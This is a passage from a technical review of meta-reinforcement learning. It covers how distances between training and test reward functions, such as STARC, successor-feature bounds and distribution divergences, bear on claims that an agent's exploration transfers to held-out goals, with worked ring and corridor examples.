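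Kim and colleagues train their task embeddings so that the distance between two embeddings matches d. In both training and test tasks, the embeddings are arranged by target speed for a running cheetah, by body mass for a walking robot, and by direction or position for agents that have to reach a goal. The form of the reward may explain this. Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti describe a typical reward for running at a target speed, which is minus the gap between the current speed and the target. For targets of 1 and 2, the two rewards differ by exactly 1 when the agent runs slower than 1 or faster than 2, and by less in between. So d roughly follows the difference in target speed, and so do the embeddings. If the agent were rewarded only for hitting the exact speed, d would hardly distinguish a near target from a distant one, as in the ring.

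The evidence for this alignment comes from t-SNE plots, which project many dimensions onto two or three. These plots keep neighbours together but can distort longer distances, so they show that the tasks are in the right order, not that they are correctly spaced. Correlating embedding distances with differences in target speed would be a stronger test.

Kim and colleagues' agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time in a simulated task where a robot arm reached for goals beyond its training region, compared with 82 per cent for the next best method. Kim and colleagues also tested versions of their system with parts left out, and each version performed worse. None of these versions left out only the task distance, so its contribution is unclear.

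Zhang and Qian built a similar system, SimBelief, for tasks with sparse rewards. Its distance between embeddings has three parts: the difference in predicted reward, the Wasserstein distance between predicted next states, and the difference between two *inverse dynamics* models, which predict the action that led from one state to the next. The last two parts give the network a training signal when rewards are rare, and Zhang and Qian report better results than earlier methods on sparse-reward robot tasks. However, in a transfer test that changes only the reward, the true dynamics are the same in every task, so any real difference must come from the reward part, which is again a raw difference.

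A third system, MetaSTAR, shows that embeddings can separate tasks without measuring how different they are. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, add a training penalty of

- ‖z₁ − z₂‖² if the embeddings z₁ and z₂ come from the same task, and
- 1/(‖z₁ − z₂‖² + ε) if they come from different tasks, where ε is a small constant.

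The penalty pulls recordings of the same task together and pushes all other pairs apart. It treats a pair of tasks with target speeds of 1.0 and 1.1 the same as a pair with speeds of 1 and 3. The rest of the training, in which the network learns to predict future observations and rewards, may still place similar tasks near each other, but it doesn't have to. This suits an agent that only needs to recognise its task, but it makes the distances hard to interpret.

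MetaSTAR learns from recordings. If a different policy produced the recordings for each task, a network can tell the tasks apart by where the agent went, without using the rewards. Qian and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of information in an embedding. The first is about states and actions, and depends on the recorded policy. The second is about rewards and next states once the states and actions are known. They design their system to keep the second kind and suppress the first. Without this safeguard, two recordings of the same task can have distant embeddings because the agents behaved differently.

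All three systems fit their embeddings to the training tasks, and no theorem limits the error in their distances to very different tasks. This is a problem for a transfer study, where the distances to unfamiliar goals matter most. A simple check is to double or negate all the rewards in a recording from a training task and feed it back to the network. Doubling the rewards does not change the goal, so if the doubled recording lands farther from the original than another task does, the distance does not measure how different the goals are.

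### The corridor results

The table gives the distance from R₃ to each of the other rewards. It omits embeddings because their distances are defined only for a particular trained network. The policy divergence is again for agents that take their preferred move with probability 0.99, and the model error is for a perfect reward model.

| Measure | 2R₃ | Shaped R₃ | −R₃ | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward gap | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
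| Model error under random behaviour | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Policy divergence | 0 | 0 | 1.50 to 3.00 | 4.50 |
| Parameter distance, table of best returns | 5.82 | 2.83 | 7.99 | 4.45 |
| Parameter distance, table of move probabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 or 1.41 | 1.73 |
| STARC distance (halved) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |

The two measures that use raw rewards fail on both copies, and the table of best returns fails on the rescaled copy. The two measures that use only the best moves pass, because no cell has tied best moves under R₃, but they place R₀ farther from R₃ than the negation. This is because an agent following the negation avoids both ends and still makes some of the same moves as one that walks right under R₃, while an agent following R₀ walks left and makes none of them.

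Of these measures, only STARC has a fixed value for unrelated rewards. Zero correlation always corresponds to about 0.71 on the halved STARC scale, but an average reward gap of 0.71 could come from a copy, an opposite or an unrelated goal, depending on the size of the rewards. To keep the simplicity of the average gap, a researcher can canonicalise both rewards with VAL, divide each by its total absolute size, and add up the absolute differences. The result is an L1-based STARC distance, which is 0 for both copies.

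## How far a test reward lies from a whole set of training rewards

EPIC and STARC each compare two reward functions, but a meta-trained agent has practised on a whole family of them. Suppose an agent trains on rooms 1 to 7 of the ring and then has to reach room 8. By STARC, the new reward is 0.494 from the rewards for the neighbouring rooms and 0.894 from the reward for the room opposite. A transfer study has to turn such a list into one relation between a reward and a set, which researchers can do in four ways:

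- The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the test reward to the closest training reward.
- The *position* of the test reward is inside the convex hull of the training rewards if it is a weighted average of them, inside their linear span if it is any other weighted sum, and outside both if no weights reproduce it.
- The *data overlap* is the share of the agent's training experience that could equally have come from the test task.
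- A *distribution divergence* compares how likely each task is in training and in testing.

### The nearest training reward

The nearest-neighbour distance depends on which tasks the researchers hold out, as well as how many. If the agent trains on rooms 1, 3, 5 and 7, the reward for each remaining room is 0.494 from the nearest training reward. If it trains on rooms 1 to 5, the reward for room 7 is 0.775 from the nearest training reward, even though the agent has trained on more rooms.

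Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) proved in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that a single close training task can be enough for transfer. In their method, a list of features φ describes what happens in a step, such as whether the agent picks up a certain type of object, and a list of weights w gives the value of each feature. The reward is φ · w, so tasks in the same environment differ only in w.

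For each training task j, the agent learns the best policy and its *successor features*, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect under that policy. Multiplying these totals by the weights of a new task gives the return that the old policy would earn there, without further practice. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted return under any of its stored policies. Its loss in the new task is then at most

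[2/(1 − γ)] × [φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε],

where φ_max is the largest size of φ and ε is the largest error in the predicted returns. The two rewards differ by at most φ_max‖w − w_j‖ on any step, which limits what the old policy can lose in the new task. The combined policy does at least as well as each stored one, apart from the ε term, so the nearest training task sets the limit.

In principle, a finite set of training tasks can therefore cover infinitely many test tasks, but the set may have to be very large. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, the values of three classes of object each ranged from −1 to 1. With a discount of 0.9 and features of size 1, limiting the loss to 1 requires more than 15,000 training tasks, so that every possible task is within 0.05 of one of them. The agent was given only 250 tasks, and its average return was still more than twice that of the best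 competing method.

In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8. However, the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so during training the agent was already learning to predict what its policies would earn under the 8 test rewards, even though it wasn't trained to pursue them.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the bound to a reward r that is not a weighted sum of the features. One picks a stand-in r′ that is, and the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times

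max|r − r′| + min_j max|r′ − r_j| + ε.

The first term is the distance from the new reward r to the stand-in r′, and the second is the distance from r′ to the nearest training reward r_j. Their sum cannot be less than the distance from r to r_j, so the best guarantee comes from using the training reward nearest to r as the stand-in. Lying inside the span does not improve this guarantee, but it helps in practice because successor features can predict returns only for rewards there.

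When the environment changes as well as the reward, having one training task close to the test task is no longer enough. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for κ, a limit on how far the transition probabilities of two tasks differ. One of these terms depends on the training task whose dynamics are furthest from the test task's, because any stored policy may choose the action. With a discount of 0.9 and features and weights of size 1, that term is 1,800κ, whereas a difference in reward weights is multiplied by only 20.

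Nikulski and colleagues trained an agent on four versions of a 3×4 grid, combining two step penalties with two degrees of slipperiness, and tested it on 620 combinations of penalty and slipperiness. The agent chose the best action in 93.6 per cent of states on average, compared with 86.7 per cent for a method that did not represent the dynamics. Nearly all the test combinations lay between the training values, so the agent mostly had to interpolate.

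### Inside the hull, inside the span or outside both

*Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu, 2025) lists gap-filling as the first of three types of transfer. Let f₁, …, f_n be the functions a system has trained on, and let f be the new one.

1. *Interpolation in the convex hull*: f = α₁f₁ + … + α_n f_n, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.
2. *Extrapolation to the linear span*: the same sum, but the weights can be any numbers.
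3. *Extrapolation outside the span*: no choice of weights gives f.

Their tasks were prediction problems rather than reward functions, but the definitions apply to both. A function encoder trains a set of neural networks as basis functions. It fits a new function with a weighted sum of them, using a few examples to find the best weights.

| Training functions | Interpolation | Extrapolation to the span | Outside the span |
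|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratics with coefficients from −3 to 3 | Many methods did moderately well | Coefficients up to 20: only the function encoder had a low error | Cubics: only the function encoder had a low error |
| Recognising 90 kinds of object | New images: function encoder best, one specialised method close | Not tested | 10 new kinds: same result |
| Locating a camera in six scenes | New images: function encoder best, all methods much worse than in training | Not tested | Seventh scene: function encoder best |
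| Predicting the motion of a robot with limbs 0.5 to 1 times the standard length | New lengths in that range: function encoder best, several methods close | Weighted sums of motions: function encoder clearly best | Limbs 1.5 to 2 times the standard: function encoder most stable, others close |

In the quadratic problem, one competing method, an autoencoder, kept producing curves like those it had trained on. With three blocks, the function encoder could only fit the best quadratic to a cubic, but with 100 it had enough freedom left to approximate the cubic itself.

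Some labels in these experiments are approximate. Ingebrand and colleagues class new limb lengths within the training range as interpolation, but when a limb length is halfway between two others, the robot's motion need not be the average of the other two motions.

Researchers can measure how far a test reward lies from the span of the training rewards by canonicalising all the rewards and finding the weighted sum of training rewards closest to the test reward. The distance is the size of the remainder divided by the size of the test reward. With a single training reward, this distance is √(1 − ρ²). For the hull, it makes sense to allow any non-negative weights, because otherwise doubling a reward could move it outside.

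The table applies this to an agent that has trained on rooms 1 to 7, using VAL as the canonical form.

| Test reward | Nearest STARC distance (halved) | Sum of training rewards with the same goal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching room 1, doubled | 0 | Room 1 | Hull |
| Avoiding room 1 | 0.449 | Rooms 3 + 5 + 7 | Hull |
| Reaching room 8 | 0.494 | −(rooms 2 + 4 + 6) | Span |
| Moving clockwise | 0.707 | None | Outside |

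Every move takes the agent between an odd-numbered room and an even-numbered one, so it enters an odd-numbered room on every second step whatever it does. Avoiding room 1 is therefore the same goal as reaching rooms 3, 5 and 7. Under this classification, avoiding room 1 requires only interpolation, even though it is the opposite of a training goal. Reaching room 8 requires extrapolation, although it is the only new goal of the same kind as the training goals.

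An earlier paper, *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024), applied the method to reward functions. The policy takes the weights that describe the current reward as an extra input. Because the weights depend linearly on the reward, blocks that can express the training rewards can also express every weighted sum of them.

This guarantees a good description of the new task but not a good policy. The policy network may receive weights unlike any it has trained on, and a small change in the reward can sometimes change the best policy abruptly. The agent also needs samples of the new reward before it can compute the weights. Ingebrand and colleagues leave aside how the agent should explore to collect them, but a study of exploration transfer sets out to test that ability.

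No finite set of blocks can express every reward in a continuous world. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the space of reward functions contains more information than any list of d numbers, so encoding a reward as such a list is necessarily an approximation.

### The same goals under two rewards

The form of the reward can decide by itself whether a new goal lies inside the span. Suppose that an agent moves around an open plane and has to reach a point g. One possible reward is minus the squared distance from its position s to the goal:

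R_g(s) = −‖s − g‖² = −‖s‖² + 2g · s − ‖g‖².

Take any three training goals that are not on one line. Every point in the plane can be written as g = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + α₃g₃ with weights that add up to 1. Applying the same weights to the three rewards gives

−‖s‖² + 2g · s − (α₁‖g₁‖² + α₂‖g₂‖² + α₃‖g₃‖²),

which differs from R_g only by a constant. If all episodes last equally long, the constant changes no preferences.

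For example, let the training goals be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the test goal be (3, 4). The weights are −6, 3 and 4, and the weighted sum of the training rewards is 18 higher than the test reward at every point. A goal inside the triangle formed by the training goals has no negative weights, so it lies in the convex hull. With this reward, every goal outside the triangle still lies in the span, however far away it is, even if it is in a withheld quadrant.

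Now suppose that the reward is 1 at g and 0 everywhere else. Every training reward is 0 at a new goal, so any weighted sum of them is also 0 there. The new goal's own reward is 1 there, so it lies outside the span, even if the new goal is a millimetre from a training goal. Walking straight to g and staying there is optimal under both this reward and the first one. Switching from the first reward to this one therefore changes every test goal from related to unrelated, even though the goals and the best behaviour stay the same.

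Published navigation tasks use rewards of both kinds. *Dream to Adapt* (2023) describes a benchmark called Navigation-2D, in which the reward is minus the plain distance to the goal and every episode lasts 100 steps. Because the distance is not squared, the reward for any new goal lies outside the span of the training rewards. It has a sharp point at the new goal, where the training rewards are all smooth, so no weighted sum of them can reproduce it.

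The test reward may still be close to the hull. On a line with training goals at 0 and 1 and a test goal at 0.5, the average of the two training rewards equals the test reward everywhere except between 0 and 1. There the average stays at −0.5, while the test reward rises to 0 at the goal. The error is never more than 0.5, but it removes the peak that marks the goal, so an agent that maximised the average could stop anywhere between 0 and 1.

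*MAME* (2019) uses a sparse version, in which the agent must reach one of four corners and gets a reward only when it is close enough. If researchers held out one corner, its reward would be outside the span of the other three. Researchers who describe test goals as inside or outside the training span should therefore give the reward formula as well as the goal positions.

### Overlap between old and new experience

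An older approach estimates similarity from the agent's data, without access to the reward function. In *Meta-Q-Learning*, Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) let an agent act in a new task for 200 steps. They then trained a classifier to tell these steps apart from steps stored during training. Its odds, β, estimate how much more likely each stored step is in the new task than in the old ones. For m stored steps, the *effective sample size*, as a fraction, is

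ESS = (Σβ)² / (m Σβ²).

If every stored step has the same odds, the ESS is 1. If only 5 of 100 stored steps could have come from the new task, and those 5 have equal odds, the ESS is 0.05. The program reuses stored steps in proportion to β. It also applies a penalty of strength λ = 1 − ESS to keep the agent's parameters near their trained values.

Fakoor and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah that had to run at a target speed. With training speeds from 0 to 2.5 and test speeds from 2.5 to 3, λ was about 0.8. When training speeds only went up to 1.5, λ was close to 1, so the old and new data hardly overlapped, and an agent that updated its parameters had to learn almost entirely from its new experience. It still earned much more than an agent that relied on its memory alone, although the results varied widely. In a variant where the new data came from a single episode, the advantage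 was small and both agents did much worse.

On the standard benchmarks of the time, a simple agent with a memory and no adaptation did about as well as established meta-RL methods. Fakoor and colleagues concluded that the training and test tasks in those benchmarks were quite similar. They also noted that some earlier studies had not explicitly separated the two sets, so an agent might have already trained on its test task.

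The effective sample size (ESS) has serious flaws as a measure of distance between goals. Suppose an agent has stored random steps from the tasks of reaching rooms 1 to 7, and a perfect classifier compares single steps, including their rewards. The ESS is then 0.75 for reaching room 8 but only 0.53 for reaching room 1, which is a training task. Few stored steps earn a reward for entering room 1, so those few get very high odds, which lowers the ESS. No stored step earns a reward for entering room 8, so the formula has no such steps to count. Doubling the reward for room 1 raises its ESS from 0.53 to 0.77, because no stored step has the doubled reward.

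### Divergence between training and test distributions

Theorists usually compare the two distributions of tasks. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied an agent that chooses among options by Thompson sampling but starts with the wrong beliefs about which tasks are likely. If P is the true distribution and P′ the one the agent assumes, its expected loss over H choices, compared with starting from P, is at most

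2H² × TV(P, P′) × B.

B is the largest gap in average reward between two options in the same task. TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of tasks under P and P′, and ranges from 0 to 1. In the proof, the wrong beliefs change each choice with probability at most 2 × TV on average. Over H choices, the run changes with probability at most 2H × TV, and a changed run can lose at most HB.

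No run can lose more than HB, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H). Suppose the corridor's right end gives 3 in a quarter of training tasks but in half of the test tasks. TV is then 0.25, but with four attempts it would have to be below 0.125 for the bound to be informative. If the test tasks never occur in training, TV is 1 and the bound is never informative.

More time can make the mismatch unimportant. Simchowitz and colleagues note that over a very long run, the agent's initial beliefs need only give the true task a tiny probability, a condition called a "grain of truth". Evidence then gradually corrects the beliefs. The number of attempts in a transfer test therefore matters as well as the distance.

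Liu measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the training distribution from the test distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average return in training exceeds the average return in testing by at most the sum of three terms:

- √(2D)/(1 − γ), for the mismatch between the distributions;
- a term for how much the agent's shared parameters depend on the particular training tasks, which falls as the number of tasks grows;
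- a term for how much each adapted policy depends on its own task, which remains even with unlimited training tasks.

No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the mismatch term alone makes the bound uninformative once D reaches 0.5. In the corridor example, D is 0.13. With a discount of 0.9, the mismatch term is 5.1, and no return can exceed 10.

In Liu's split of this divergence, D is at most

D(starting states) + (H + 1) × max[D(dynamics) + D(rewards)],

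where the maximum is over states and actions and H is now the length of an episode. If a test changes only the rewards, the other two divergences are zero. Total variation offers no such split, so the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues treats a task as a single block.

However, the split is of little use for comparing two ordinary reward functions. Suppose a step always gives 1 in one task and 1.001 in the other. The first task's reward has probability zero in the second, so D(rewards) is infinite. The same is true of any two different deterministic rewards, including R and 2R. Total variation stays finite but is 1 for every such pair. Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ makes D(rewards) finite, at (r − r′)²/(2σ²) for mean rewards r and r′, but this is just the raw reward gap squared and rescaled, and it has the same faults.

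Liu also gives a bound for an agent that trains on a broad set of tasks and is tested on a subset of them. The bound is a sum over all training tasks, divided by the number of training tasks in the tested subset. Only adding tasks from that subset increases the divisor, so adding weakly related tasks helps only if they improve what the agent learns across tasks.

Liu warns that such additions may even raise the bound. In the formula, however, a task outside the subset adds zero to the sum, so any increase could only come from that task's effect on the other terms. The result also does not apply to goals absent from training, because the divisor would be zero.

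Liu suggests the Wasserstein distance as another possible basis for bounds of this kind. It accounts for how far apart the tasks are, so test goals just outside a withheld region would be closer to the training goals than a reward for standing still would be. It requires a distance between individual tasks, such as STARC, so it also ignores whatever that distance ignores.

### What a large distance does not show

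All these guarantees are upper bounds, so a small distance ensures a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large. In the ring, for example, with one feature per room and a discount of 0.9, the successor-feature bound on the loss between two neighbouring goals is 28.3, although the best possible return is only 5.26 and a single policy can be optimal for both goals.

Proving that transfer must fail would require a lower bound on the loss. Simchowitz and colleagues prove one, but it shows only that the loss comes within a factor of about four of their upper bound for some specially constructed pairs of distributions, with many more options than attempts. STARC's lower bound similarly guarantees only that some change of policy would cause a loss, not that a trained agent would make that change.

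This limits what a transfer study can conclude from its distances. If the test reward is very close to a training reward, theory already predicts that the old policy will do well, so success is weak evidence of a general tendency to explore. If the test reward is far away, no theorem predicts failure, so success does not show that the agent overcame any difficulty. The goals may share something that the distance does not measure. For example, an agent that learned to search by walking once around the ring will find the rewarded room wherever it is, however far apart the rewards are.

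## When two goals call for the same exploration

Reward distances compare what agents should do once they know their goals. But an agent explores before it knows its goal, and how it should explore depends on where it can find out what the goal is. To judge whether exploration should transfer between tasks, researchers need to compare how an agent should explore in each one.

### The cost of searching the old way

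Let P be the training family, Q the family that the test tasks come from, and e_P the way of exploring that the agent learned on P. Let C_Q(e) be the average cost of exploring tasks from Q in some way e, counted in steps or in lost return. The *exploration gap* is then

C_Q(e_P) − min C_Q(e),

where the minimum covers every way of exploring that doesn't depend on knowing in advance which task has been drawn from Q. A gap of 0 means that the old exploration is as good as any for the new tasks. This is a construction for judging claims of transfer, and the name is not standard, but the formula has close published relatives.

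Suppose the agent starts in room 8 of the ring, and the goal is equally likely to be in any of the other seven rooms. The agent can't see the goal and has to enter the room to get the reward. Walking clockwise finds the goal in (1 + 2 + … + 7)/7 = 4 steps on average. No search does better, because n steps can check at most n rooms. If researchers never put the goal in room 5 during training, walking clockwise is still the best search for the other six goals, and it passes through room 5 on the way to room 6. The agent therefore finds the unseen goal in 5 steps, just as it would if it had trained on all seven.

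Now suppose the training goals were only in rooms 1 and 2. The agent again learns to walk clockwise, but it never has to take more than two steps. Nothing in its training determines what it does after finding both rooms empty. If it keeps going, it needs the following number of steps for each new goal:

| Test goal | Learned search | Shortest route | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
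| Room 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Room 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Room 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Room 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Rooms 4 and 7 are both at a STARC distance of 0.775 from the nearest training goal, but the learned search is perfect for room 4 and the worst possible for room 7. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that reaches room 7 on its seventh step and then keeps re-entering it earns 2.80, while one that turns the other way at the start earns 5.26.

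The table treats each test goal as its own family, so the best "exploration" is to go straight to the goal. By that standard, an agent that trained on all seven rooms and walks clockwise also wastes 6 steps on room 7. If the test goal could have been in any room, those steps were reasonable because the agent didn't know where the goal was, and the average gap is 0. Researchers who report a gap therefore have to say which family the test goals came from. They should also measure how the agent they trained searches, because an equally good agent might have learned to walk anticlockwise.

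### Published relatives of the gap

The closest measure is a form of regret that Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) use in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*. They compare a policy with the *Bayes-optimal* policy, the one with the best average result over the true distribution of tasks. In one of their examples, a goal is hidden on a semicircle, and the Bayes-optimal agent searches along the curve, then goes straight to the goal in later episodes. *MAMBA* (2024) measures generalisation with the same regret.

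Rimon and colleagues wanted to know how many training tasks an agent needs when the test tasks come from the same distribution. They prove that an agent which plans for an estimated distribution f̂ instead of the true one, f, has a regret of at most

2C_max T ‖f − f̂‖₁,

where C_max is the largest cost of a step, T is the number of steps, and the last factor adds up the differences between the two distributions. One can put the training family in place of f̂ and the test family in place of f. Like the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, however, this one is uninformative when the two families have no task in common. It is the same for room 4 as for room 7, so it can't replace measuring the search itself.

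Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use the stricter benchmark, the best policy for the test task itself. They argue that an average over tasks can hide a bad result on the worst one. Their agent knows every possible task in advance and only has to work out which one it is in. They prove that if the only guarantee is that each pair of tasks can be told apart by some action, the agent's regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

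### Penalties and signs

Negating a reward function produces a goal at the maximum distance from the original, but it doesn't change where the agent can learn about the reward. If the hidden room gives −1 instead of 1, the agent can find it with the same walk, because a penalty identifies the room as clearly as a reward does.

If penalties count from the start, the agent does better to step back and forth between rooms 8 and 1 than to search for the room with the penalty. If room 1 turns out to be the bad one, it can use room 7 instead. With a discount of 0.9, this loses 0.14 on average, while walking on until it meets the penalty loses 0.75. The exploration gap is therefore 0 if the test is to locate the room and 0.60 if the test is to earn the best return. A study that negates its rewards has to specify which it is testing.

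A sign that names the goal room can change the search without changing any reward. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when all seven rooms are equally likely to contain it.

| Position of the sign | Best search | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | Walk around the ring | 4 |
| Room 8, where the agent starts | Go straight to the goal | 2.29 |
| Room 1 | Step clockwise, read the sign, take the shortest route | 3.14 |
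| Room 7 | Step anticlockwise, read the sign, take the shortest route | 3.14 |
| Room 4 | Walk around the ring | 4 |

The sign in room 4 is useless because an agent that has walked there has already checked half the ring, and continuing in the same direction is the shortest route to the remaining rooms. Suppose an agent trains with the sign in room 1 and researchers then move it to room 7. The reward functions stay the same, so every reward distance is 0, but the agent sets off in the wrong direction. If it keeps walking around the ring, it needs 4 steps on average instead of 3.14.

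Signs can also make very different goals call for the same exploration. If the agent has one free episode that is too short for a full circuit, reading the sign is the best use of it whatever the goals are. Mutti and Tamar call such behaviour a *revealing policy*, and give the example of lighting a torch before crossing unknown ground in the dark. They prove that when a few such policies are enough to identify any task, regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of tasks.

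### DREAM and the separation of exploring from exploiting

In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built a system around this difference between gathering information and using it. They noticed that agents trained on reward alone can get stuck. In a kitchen, for example, an agent earns nothing for finding the ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook with them until it finds them.

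DREAM trains two policies. During training, every problem has an identity number, which the system turns into an encoding. The exploitation policy learns to solve the problem from this encoding, while a penalty removes any information the policy does not need. The exploration policy earns a reward for each step that makes the encoding easier to predict from what the agent has seen. In a test, the identity number is useless, so the agent explores for one episode and the exploitation policy then works from the predicted encoding.

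Liu and colleagues designed tasks in which exploring and exploiting involve very different behavior. The agent is told its goal in each episode but has to discover how the environment is arranged.

| Task | What the agent must discover | DREAM's exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with four useful buses and some useless ones | Where each useful bus goes | Rides three useful buses and infers the fourth |
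| The same grid with a map | Where each bus goes | Visits the map |
| Cooking | Which ingredient is in each of three fridges | Checks every fridge |
| 3D room | Which colour of object to collect | Walks around a barrier to read a sign |

DREAM's returns were 90 per cent higher than those of the best existing methods. In the cooking task, E-RL², a variant of RL² trained on reward alone, earned 3.8 times less than DREAM and did only slightly better than an agent that did not explore. In the 3D room, the methods trained on reward alone never learned to read the sign and avoided all the objects, since the wrong one carried a penalty. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty on unneeded information, DREAM also explored the useless buses.

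The four goals in the map task are in different places and need different buses, but they all call for the same exploration, visiting the map. Shared exploration also limits what DREAM's success on held-out problems can show. In the cooking task, Liu and colleagues trained on 63 of the 64 ways to fill the fridges and tested on the remaining one. DREAM did nearly as well as possible, but checking every fridge is the best exploration for all 64, so the exploration gap was 0 by design. The results also can't support premise 3, that exploration came from training on the task reward, because DREAM's exploration policy is rewarded directly for gathering information.

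DREAM's design would nevertheless make the exploration gap easy to measure. Researchers could freeze an exploration policy trained on one family of goals, train a new exploitation policy on what it discovers in another family, and compare the result with that from exploration trained for the new family. Many older benchmarks can't support this test. Liu and colleagues point out that when tasks differ only in something like a robot's target running speed, the best way to explore is to try different speeds. An agent that appears to explore well for a new target speed may therefore only be using its ability to run.

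### Controls for a claim of transfer

Even with a well-chosen test family, success can have explanations other than transfer, the simplest being chance. An agent that moves at random on the ring needs 12 steps on average to find a goal, so the clockwise walker's 4 steps are a real improvement. But for a goal in room 7 alone, random movement takes 7 steps on average, the same number as the agent trained on rooms 1 and 2. Without a random baseline, researchers could mistake this agent's success in finding the unseen goal for transfer.

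An untrained network is a separate baseline from random action, because it doesn't necessarily act at random. One that happens to move right in every room will walk around the ring and match the best possible search. That search scores only 0.82 on Rentschler and Roberts's scale, because an oracle that knows where the goal is sets the top of the scale, and it needs only 2.29 steps on average. Rentschler and Roberts also filled each agent's memory with the results of random actions before testing it. If those results come from the test task, the agent starts with some of the exploring already done.

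A test with no reward signal shows whether the agent searches or merely follows rewards that lead it to the goal. Researchers have to measure coverage in such a test because there is no reward to count. The clockwise walker sees every room of the ring in 7 steps, whereas a random walker takes 28 on average. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) used this kind of comparison in the video game Doom, where an agent with a built-in curiosity reward but no reward from the game visited many more rooms than a random agent. The result shows the effect of the curiosity reward. Researchers also have to distinguish coverage from success at a task, since Grigsby and colleagues found that their agent's exploration mode reached hidden targets at a rate near chance.

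An agent's behavior when the reward returns is just as informative. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a reward function, rather than a policy, to guide new agents that start out acting at random. In one task, the goal was hidden somewhere in a set of rooms and stayed there for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, then to keep returning to it. Two standard novelty bonuses kept agents exploring after they had found it. A transfer study can use the same contrast to distinguish an agent that explores because information is useful from one that explores regardless.

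Changing the dynamics tests whether the agent has learned how to search or just a fixed sequence of moves. Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down in a task where agents had to find out which of three objects were worth collecting. Policies trained with RL² and MAML did badly after the change, but the learned reward still worked because it depended on where agents went and not on which actions took them there. However, each new agent trained with this reward has to learn how to move from the beginning.

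The choice of change matters because some searches still work afterwards by luck. If researchers swap the two moves on the ring, the clockwise walker goes anticlockwise and still needs 4 steps on average. An agent that has learned to go to room 7 to read a sign ends up in room 1 instead. The agent that trained on rooms 1 and 2 now finds a goal in room 7 in one step, which looks like excellent transfer.

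The last control is to remove any built-in novelty bonus. In *MetaCURE* (2020), removing such a bonus showed that it was critical for efficient exploration, so the efficiency came largely from the designers' choice. The bonus has to be absent from training as well as from the test, because it shapes the policy during training.

### What a world model transfers and what a policy transfers

An agent may also do well on a new goal because it has an accurate *world model*, which predicts the results of actions. It can use this model to plan a route to any reward it learns about, even if it has no particular tendency to explore.

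Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, tried to separate the two. They pretrained agents without task rewards, using a bonus for observations the agent could not yet predict well. Then they removed the bonus and trained the agents on task rewards alone. Some agents planned with a world model, while others learned the value of actions directly. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, the agents had 150 million steps of pretraining and 1 million with the task reward. Crafter's score is a kind of average success rate that gives extra weight to rare achievements.

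| Pretraining | Training on the task | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| With a world model | With a world model | 16.4 |
| With a world model | Without | 8.8 |
| Without | With a world model | 6.2 |
| Without | Without | 6.7 |
| None | With a world model | 4.4 |

Walker and colleagues then transferred the best agent's components a few at a time and reset the rest. Transferring the parts that estimate reward and value made no visible difference. Transferring the exploring policy helped, and adding the world model helped further. So an agent's success on a new goal can depend on both the policy and the world model, and the total score doesn't separate their contributions.

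This is a better separation than in most transfer studies, but it doesn't isolate exploration. A policy pretrained for 150 million steps has also learned practical skills, such as how to gather materials, and these transfer along with any habit of searching. The agents kept learning during the million steps on the task, so the scores partly measure how fast they learned. The exploration came from a built-in bonus, so the study can't support premise 3 either.

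The benefit shrank when the environment changed. In RoboDesk, where a robot arm handles the same objects in both phases, pretraining with a world model made learning faster but did not improve the final result. In Meta-World, where the test tasks had new objects, pretraining with a world model gave a small advantage for about the first 20 million frames, and pretraining without one was worse than no pretraining. Walker and colleagues suggest that the agent could reuse only what it had learned about the arm, and that this was not enough.

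Later work with real robots fits that explanation. In *Simulation Distillation* (2026), a world model pretrained in simulation did not predict that a four-legged robot's feet would slip on a real surface. After further training on real data, it predicted the slipping and produced different plans. The researchers kept the part of the model that predicts reward unchanged, since detailed reward labels are rarely available outside simulation. They consider this an advantage of the method, but it means they did not test whether retraining that part would have helped.

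## Held-out goals in simulated control and navigation

The reward formulas and the training and test goals of meta-RL benchmarks are public, so anyone can calculate how far apart the two sets of goals are. The studies report returns and success rates, but none reports an EPIC or STARC distance between training and test goals. The distances, positions and judgements about exploration below are therefore this report's own, derived from the published definitions, with any extra assumptions stated.

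### Running speeds and directions

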